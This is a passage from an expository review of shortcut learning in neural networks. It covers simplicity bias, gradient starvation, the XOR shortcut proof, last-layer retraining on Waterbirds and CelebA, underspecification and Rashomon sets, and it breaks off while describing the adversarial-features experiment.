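So such a network relies more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, and the network relies more on the shortcut once its amplification is 1.24 times that of the core feature. This threshold is rough, because the derivation assumes that the features vary little within each class and replaces the kernel with a simpler curve. The difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so it may be slight near the threshold.

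The same thing happens with images. The researchers drew pictures containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave one feature's value. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's.

### When a network uses only the simplest feature

Earlier experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had produced a more extreme result. The paper counts a feature as simpler if the boundary that separates the classes with it needs fewer straight pieces. For example, colour can separate white swans from bears with one straight piece, except for polar bears. Shape needs more pieces but is almost always right.

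In one test, researchers placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph in each picture. One class had a zero above a car and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between pictures had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. The photographs could be learned too, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

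*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with small networks and found that longer training did not help. The networks even seemed to lose the traces of other features in their random starting weights.

In that test the two features were about equally predictive. Shah and colleagues then built a dataset in which the complex features were more predictive. One simple feature predicted the class correctly 95% of the time. Each complex feature predicted it every time, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along the feature, so separating them took six cuts. Networks trained on this data reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.

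This is the best evidence that ease of learning can outweigh how predictive a feature is. About one training example in twenty was an exception to the simple feature, and the networks labelled most of these correctly in training. They had presumably memorised each exception individually, because what they learned did not help with new ones. However, the bands are an artificial kind of complexity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

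### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

An easier feature's head start matters more if the harder feature never catches up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described one reason this may happen, called gradient starvation, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

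The argument starts from the usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. An example's effect on the weights depends on the slope of this loss, whose size is 1/(1 + e^m). That is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.05 at a margin of 2.94, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut gives the right answer for an example, the example has less effect on every weight, including those that would use the core feature.

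Suppose that in the 1,000 cow and camel photographs the animal's shape is now always right, while the background is still wrong in 50. At the start, each photograph pulls towards using the shape with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500. If the network learns the background first, its margin rises on the 950 photographs where the background is right and falls on the other 50. The background stops gaining weight when the two sets pull equally hard in opposite directions, at a margin of log(950/50), or 2.94, where 950 × 0.05 and 50 × 0.95 both equal 47.5. Both sets still pull towards the shape, but their total is now 95, about a fifth of what it was. If the background were wrong in only one photograph, the total would be 2, and if it were wrong in none, the total would keep shrinking towards zero.

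*Gradient Starvation* defines the effect formally. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature and z₂ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening one lowers the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and training couples them. Its "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, however, and Hermann and colleagues designed their experiments partly to separate the two.

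The paper also gives an example with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it keeps the margins small and so the examples continue to influence training.

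### A proof with one shortcut and one harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow this competition through a whole training run in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each of their examples is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

y = −x₁x₂

The label is +1 if the two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, which is why the rule is hard to learn. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples (the majority group) and the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). The other numbers are random noise.

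The network has two layers of weights, and training adjusts both at once using a fresh batch of examples at every step. Its units start with small random weights, and training then passes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's weight on the output, so that every unit pushes the answer towards the shortcut's value.
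- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar rate, but from a base smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the value of the shortcut.
- For the rest of training, the margin on the majority group is large, so those examples pull only weakly. The shortcut weights grow more slowly but don't shrink, and the XOR weights barely grow at all.

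According to the theorem, majority accuracy at the end of such a run tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0 as d increases. The run uses roughly d times a power of log d examples. Earlier work had shown that this is enough for a network of this kind to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut, rather than a lack of data, prevents the network from learning the core feature.

The theorem also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority group becomes a vanishing share of the data as the dimension grows. This keeps the shortcut weights from shrinking in the last phase. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut eventually reaches the balance point from the photograph example, a margin of γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), and the minority examples keep pulling towards the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long an idealised single unit then takes for its XOR weight, starting at a small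 value s₀, to catch up with its shortcut weight:

time = log(√γ / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

With s₀ at 0.01, reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes the wait about five times as long, and reducing it to 0.1% makes the wait about 32 times as long.

Real networks may be slower than this idealised unit. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a minority share of 10%, the XOR rule stayed suppressed throughout the plotted run. With larger minority shares, some units began to learn it after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network went on to classify both groups correctly.

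### Two skews that mislead even an easy task

In the XOR data, the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks without that disadvantage, in which a linear boundary on the core feature alone classifies every example correctly and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. Models still used the shortcut, and the researchers traced this to two kinds of imbalance in the data, which they call skews.

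A geometric skew concerns how large a model's weights must be. A linear model trained long enough on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more difficult cases. A model that uses only the core feature must fit all the examples with it. Its weights can be smaller if it uses the shortcut for most of the majority group's margin and the core feature mainly for the small minority.

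Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for everything. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 gets the wrong label. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on w falls to zero.

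A statistical skew comes from how often each kind of example occurs. At the start of training, all examples affect the model's weights equally, so if the shortcut is right in a share p of them, the first steps give it weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps remove this weight slowly, because by then most examples have large margins and little effect on the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without a geometric skew, the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature falls only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence remaining after 1,000 units of time doesn't halve until 1,000,000 units.

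To isolate the statistical skew, they made two copies of every training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, even though the duplication added no new images and every image still appeared with both versions of the shortcut.

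### What is easy depends on the learner

If ease of learning matters, changing the learner should change which features it relies on, even on the same data. It does, although the results are not all consistent.

The learning rate, the size of each training step, affects how much a model relies on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on data with known shortcuts. Larger rates, up to the point where training broke down, consistently reduced reliance on the shortcut. The researchers' explanation is that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it is confidently wrong about the exceptions while it still follows the shortcut. An exception with a margin of −3 has about 63 times the loss of an ordinary example with a margin of 3. If the outputs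 double, the ratio rises to about 2,400, and the exceptions dominate the next step. In the experiments, networks did better on balanced tests when exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report the opposite for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, which were less inclined to rely entirely on shortcuts planted by the researchers when trained at lower learning rates. The two results may be compatible, because the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues describe requires exceptions in the data, and a planted shortcut that always matches the label has none.

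The number of examples in each training step, called the batch size, also affects shortcut bias. Li, Gai and Zhang, in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that smaller batches reduced this bias, while random noise in the images increased it. They also prove that small batches have an advantage over using all the data at once, but the proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the core feature.

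The optimiser, the rule for updating a model's weights during training, can also affect which features the model relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two common optimisers on images of digits with a coloured patch in the corner that indicated the class. When the researchers switched the patch colours for the test, a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) classified 66.6% of the images correctly, compared with 86% for the same network trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

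SGD's bias towards the easiest feature doesn't make it worse in general. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on images of digits where a single pixel of varying brightness gave away the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the easier feature to learn. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then favoured the pixel over the digit.

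The network's design also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with plain layered networks on puzzles about whether a hidden set of bits has an odd or even sum. Transformers handled unreliable features better but had difficulty learning complex ones, even when these were highly predictive. The plain networks showed the reverse pattern and gained more from extra data. But the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so the design may not account for all of the difference. In Suhail and colleagues' comparison, image transformers that lacked information about the position of each part of the picture made almost no use of the real features once a shortcut was present.

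This variation could make the view circular. If researchers can identify the easy feature only by seeing which one a network uses, then saying that networks use the easy feature explains nothing. Paren lists several competing definitions of a simple feature, including one that needs few straight cuts, one that a small model can learn, and one that is easy to read from a network before training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic datasets, which compares a feature with the patterns that a network will learn fastest, judging by its kernel. Such a measure could make the view testable, provided researchers calculate it before they know which feature the network uses.

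### The reply from those who stress the data

People who think the data determine which features a model relies on can reply, with good reason, that availability matters only where the data leave the shortcut useful. For the linear models they study, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that reliance on the shortcut disappears when both skews do. The XOR results also support this reply, because the network relies entirely on the shortcut only when exceptions become vanishingly rare, and it learns the real rule when there are enough of them. Large learning rates also seem to help by letting the network make better use of exceptions, but only if the data contain some.

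The reply holds only if "useful" means that a shortcut predicts the label on its own, before the network has learned anything better. The core feature in the XOR data is always right, as are the complex features in Shah and colleagues' last experiment. The shortcuts therefore add no information for a network that has learned these features, yet the networks used them anyway. Under this definition of "useful", a network can start relying on a shortcut only if the data make it predictive, but how many exceptions it takes to end that reliance depends on the learner.

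That number can be high when a network sees the same examples repeatedly. The XOR network received new examples at every step, so it could not memorise the exceptions. The Waterbirds network could memorise exceptions, and it labelled all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training. Once a network has memorised an exception, it classifies that example with a comfortable margin, and the example has almost no further effect in moving the network towards the core feature.

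Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on natural images, using Waterbirds pictures in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking out its colour. Each change raised accuracy on those birds at a given level of background predictivity.

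Altered pictures are different data, as someone who stresses the data could point out, but a developer who judged the collection by counting the birds of each kind on each background would have found no difference.

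## The view that the right features are learned but given too little weight

A network that relies on a shortcut may still compute the core feature but give it too little weight in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is common, even in networks that get most examples wrong when the shortcut fails. If they are right, a developer can often repair such a network without retraining most of it.

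### A feature extractor and a final weighting

Nearly all of an image network's layers make up its feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers. In ResNet-50, the network used in most Waterbirds experiments, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

Suppose the extractor for the cow and camel photographs produced only two numbers, s for the animal's shape and b for the background. Each is +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel. The last layer computes the log odds of a cow:

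score = w_s s + w_b b

On the original 1,000 photographs, the best weights are w_s = log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and w_b = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A clearly visible camel on grass scores −2.20 + 2.94 = 0.74, so the network classifies it as a cow. Refitting the two weights on 100 photographs, 25 of each kind, without changing the extractor, lowers the best w_b to 0 and leaves w_s at 2.20, so the network then classifies by shape.

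Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether real feature extractors supply something like s. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
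|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With no background in the picture, the three networks recognised the birds almost equally well. The score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the formula above. But all three networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned a good deal about birds.

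### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a repair method called Deep Feature Reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the skewed data.
2. Freeze the extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Gather a small set of new examples, with equal numbers from every group.
4. Run them through the extractor and fit a new last layer to the numbers that come out, using logistic regression.

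On Waterbirds, the new layer needed only about 500 images. That is few for 2,048 weights, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero and averaged the weights from ten fits on different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The leading method at the time was group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues had applied to large networks in the study that introduced Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

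training objective = max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

For the cow and camel photographs, this objective favours the shape rule because the background rule fails completely on two of the groups. During training, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also does little for a network that can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, and minimising the highest group loss is little different from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell whether someone is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender can serve as a shortcut. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO reached 86.7% with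 a strong penalty on large weights and 88.3% when the researchers stopped training early.

Kirichenko and colleagues set their results beside the best published ones for Group DRO in 2022:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
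| Last-layer retraining | Validation set only | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Both methods lower average accuracy, because the shortcut does help on pictures in the training proportions.

The best evidence for the view comes from refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared two networks on Waterbirds. Refitting raised the worst-group score of the network from ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the score of the network trained with Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. If the Group DRO network had learned more about birds, it should have stayed ahead after refitting. Its initial advantage seems to have come mainly from a better last layer, and refitting did not further improve the best Group DRO runs on most of the datasets.

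### How little balanced data is enough

A developer with a large, skewed dataset may need only a few hundred well-chosen examples to refit the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing every exception from the data used to train the extractor, then refitting the last layer on a balanced sample that included exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

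This did better on CelebA than training the network on the blond men and then refitting on the same training images, which gave 80.7%. Memorisation is a likely reason, since photographs that the network has memorised give little indication of which weights to change.

The small balanced set cannot replace the large training set. Training all the layers from scratch on the balanced images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

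It is also not enough for the small set to match the population's proportions. Some earlier work had suggested that refitting on fresh data helps even if those data are as skewed as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first tested whether this happens because training squeezes the examples of each class together inside the network, and found no support for that explanation. They then varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the refitting set, holding the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training on all the data only when the refitting set was better balanced than the training set.

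A network refitted at a given ratio did about as well on its worst group as one trained entirely at that ratio. Across ratios, the two scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a collection of online comments. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell near a ratio of 1, so exact balance was not always best.

People who think the range of the data determines a model's features can fairly count this as support, because the balance of the examples again determines how much the model relies on the shortcut. But they have to accept that the balance of the last few hundred examples can account for most of the effect.

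Last-layer retraining has remained effective. Izmailov and colleagues applied it to a larger network with broader pretraining and raised worst-group accuracy to 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Hill and colleagues expect that versions without group labels, including those that find likely exceptions automatically, will not outperform retraining on fully balanced data. They also note that nobody has explained why ordinary training learns core features alongside spurious ones.

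### Where a shortcut sits in the network

If only the final weighting were wrong, a feature extractor trained on skewed data would be as good as one trained on clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training different parts of a network on different data. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of small photographs with a digit added in one corner. Each dataset had a clean version, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label, and a skewed version. In the stronger skew, they replaced an average of 127 of every 128 images with ones in which the shortcut matched the label.

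They divided each network into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth, and trained two copies side by side from the same starting weights. At each step one copy received a clean batch and the other the skewed version of that batch. The copies shared some blocks, which learned only from the clean batch. The second copy's other blocks learned from the skewed batch and adapted to the shared blocks during training. The researchers also ran the reverse, with the shared blocks learning only from skewed data. The rest of the training stayed the same, so a difference in error on clean test images reflects which blocks learned from the skewed data.

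They defined two measures for any set of blocks B:

spurious feature encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(B clean, the rest skewed)

core feature forgetting = error(B skewed, the rest clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding is the error that disappears if B never learns from the shortcut. Forgetting is the error that remains if only B has learned from it. The results for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with B as the whole extractor, work out as follows:

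| Extractor learned from | Last layer learned from | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.4% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2.2% |

A last layer trained on clean data removes about two-thirds of the error that the skew added. Under the stronger skew, the share was between 67% and 88% across all the datasets and networks. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which most of the damage is in the final weighting but the extractor has also lost some of the core feature. Practical repairs may remove less of the error, because these last layers learned from a full clean dataset rather than a few hundred images.

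However, the last row of the table shows that a clean extractor removes nearly all of the added error even when the last layer learns from skewed data. The case for attributing the error to the extractor is therefore at least as strong as the case for attributing it to the last layer. The last layer can give the background too much weight only if the extractor supplies it in a form that is easy to use.

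Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread throughout a network, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and late layers mostly losing the core one. No single block accounted for the whole effect. On the photographs with digits, the best choice of one clean block in an otherwise skewed network removed between 49% and 76% of the added error, depending on the network. The blocks' individual shares added up to well over 100% in three of the four networks, so their contributions overlap and a developer can't trace the problem to one faulty block.

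"Early" is a loose description, though. In one network, two blocks near the start accounted for 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. On CelebA, the block just before the last layer accounted for 59% to 65% of the encoding in all four networks, perhaps because gender is harder to compute than a digit. Most of the forgetting in "late layers" was in the last layer, which refitting replaces.

### Telling a missing feature from an underweighted one

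A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train on a frozen extractor's output to test whether a property can be read from it. A refitted last layer is a linear probe for the label. If its worst-group accuracy on new, balanced data is close to that of a network trained without the shortcut, the extractor had learned the core feature, but the original last layer gave it too little weight. If the probe does no better than one trained on an extractor that had no reason to learn the core feature, the original extractor probably never learned it either, and reweighting can't add it.

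Kirichenko and colleagues ran such probes on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, probes identified the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. When the digit always matched, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. In that case, probes still did well if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

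The researchers also probed networks trained only on the upper digits, and the probes reached 92.5% for lower digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The clothing and vehicle scores were about as high as those from networks trained on whole pictures with a perfect shortcut. The whole-picture networks' high score for clothing is therefore poor evidence that they had learned anything about clothing, since features useful for digits were enough to match it.

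Earlier training on other data causes the same difficulty in Waterbirds. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.7% on the worst group after a last layer was fitted to it. Izmailov and colleagues also tested a larger network whose earlier training data included many of the same bird types. It scored 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of what networks learn.

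When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, refitting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many images, worst-group accuracy still reached 85.0%. Reweighting should therefore work if the training data or some earlier collection was sufficient for the network to learn the core feature. It should fail if neither was, or if the shortcut suppresses the core feature during training, as in the theorem of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

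Some networks fall between these cases because they compute the core feature but mix it with the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, refitted a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did, so they pasted patches onto malignant images to fill the missing group. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, previously the worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group.

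Part of this change probably comes from the refitting set's class balance rather than from patches. Malignant images made up 12% of the training set and half of the refitting set, which by itself would make the network classify more images as malignant. Before refitting, the network was also about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch.

Heat maps of individual units in the extractor's output give more direct evidence of mixing. Le and colleagues found some units that responded to the lesion, some that responded to the patch, and some that responded to the lesion until a patch appeared and then switched to the patch. The refitted layer dropped many of the patch units but kept some of the mixed ones. The researchers acknowledge that heat maps can mislead. If these are accurate, though, reweighting a mixed unit cannot remove its response to the patch and keep its response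 to the lesion, so the last layer would need other units to cancel the response to the patch.

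## The view that the data allow many equally good choices of feature

Refitting the last layer repairs only one network. If the developer trained again on the same data with a different random seed, the new network might rely on other features and still make about as many mistakes. On this view, a question about "the model's most important features" has no single answer, because many models are consistent with the data and training procedure, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

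D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples set aside from the same source as the training data). A developer who compares these models only on held-out data can't tell them apart, even if they would behave very differently on data from other sources.

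Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. Yet under the standard equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second. More early counts would not distinguish between them, so epidemiologists bring in other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

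### Retraining with different random numbers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two of these networks gave different answers 16% of the time.

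These scores show that the networks differ, but not which features they use. An experiment with BERT, an early language model, comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at this task. The researchers then compared each model's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings when "man" replaced "woman". The gap between the two ratings measures reliance on gender. Across professions, the correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model.

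An experiment on genetics makes the choice of feature most explicit. Polygenic risk scores predict a trait from many genetic variants. Because some variants nearly always occur together, researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, using different variants from the same clusters. The scores did about equally well on British participants, the group that had supplied the training data. On other participants, errors varied much more from one score to another, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of only 0.135. Researchers therefore could not have told from the British data alone which variants would work in other populations.

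Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records showed a similar result. They can use the timing of blood tests, which partly reflects ward routines. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant tests, two models that differed only in their random seed responded very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. Another model, trained without the time stamps, predicted just as well on ordinary test data. Models could therefore perform equally well on these data whether or not they relied on the time of day.

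But chance accounts for only part of what went wrong in these experiments. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, far more than the differences between seeds, and every BERT model had some gender correlation. In Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles, all four networks relied on the digit. The random seed seems to matter most when several features are similarly predictive and similarly easy to learn.

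### How far reliance can vary among good models

Retraining samples a few of the possible models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead look for the extremes. They start with a reference model and a small margin ε, and define the Rashomon set as every model of a given type that does nearly as well:

Rashomon set = all models f with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

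The name comes from a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For each model in the set, they measure its reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature, which means giving each example the value from another example chosen at random:

model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss with the data intact

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The lowest and highest values across the Rashomon set show how little and how much a good model can rely on the feature.

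Suppose a farmer wants to predict a calf's age from its length and height. All three quantities are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with age, and the two have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The model multiplies length by a coefficient b_L and height by b_H, then adds the results. For squared error, Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models becomes

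reliance on length = 1 + (2 / loss) × b_L × (0.8 − 0.95 b_H)

| Model | Loss | Reliance on length | Reliance on height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (b_L = 0.8) | 0.360 | 4.56 | 1 |
| Height only (b_H = 0.8) | 0.360 | 1 | 4.56 |
| Both equally (0.41 each) | 0.344 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The first two models are equally accurate, and their loss is less than 5% above the lowest possible. If the farmer accepts any model within that 5% margin, an acceptable model can rely on length to any degree, from not at all to completely. The claim that length is the most important feature would then be true of one acceptable model and false of another.

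More calves of the same kind would show more clearly that using both measurements is slightly better, but they would not change these ranges. Calves whose length and height were less closely correlated could change them. If the correlation were only 0.5, with age depending on both measurements as before, leaving one out would raise the loss by 37%, and neither single-measurement model would be acceptable. People who stress the data can therefore fairly say that the set of good models is large partly because the collection contains too few long, short-legged calves.

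Scrambling is also flawed when features are correlated, because it creates calves with impossible proportions. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which swaps the values of one feature only between examples that match on the others. For the model that uses length alone, swapping lengths only between calves of the same height lowers the measured reliance on length from 4.56 to about 1.18, assuming normally distributed measurements. The model uses length heavily, but height could supply most of the same information.

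The range of reliance on a feature across good models can still be narrow enough to be informative. Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they built models that predict its scores for defendants in a Florida county. Among models within a margin of about 10%, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model of that type therefore relied more on the second group than any did on the first. Applying this conclusion to COMPAS itself requires assuming that one of the good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

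The result also depends on which models count as good. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, found large differences in two measures of racial and gender fairness among simple sets of rules fitted to COMPAS data. But the accuracy of those rule sets ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, so they were equally good only by a loose definition. The type of model matters too. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set containing only decision trees with one containing several types of model. On a common scale, the importance of a feature about prior offences was close to either 0 or 1 in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many of the models in the mixed set.

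### When the best model relies on a spurious feature

Any network that learns the original cow and camel collection well, even perfectly, should follow the background, so chance has little to do with this defect. D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification. They give the example of a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show. If so, the ink carries extra information about the diagnosis, and the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it.

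Retraining helps tell the two failures apart. If every retrained model has the same defect, the likely cause is the data or a bias built into the learning algorithm, and a developer may have to give up some accuracy on held-out data to remove it. If only some have it, the developer can choose a model without it, or add a constraint to training, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that features people would dismiss as meaningless can be predictive. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They proposed that the alterations change real features that people don't notice, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

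In their terms, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

A useful feature is robust if it stays positively correlated with the correct label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image, and non-robust if it does not. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it favors robust features.

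To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a wrong class for each training image, adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

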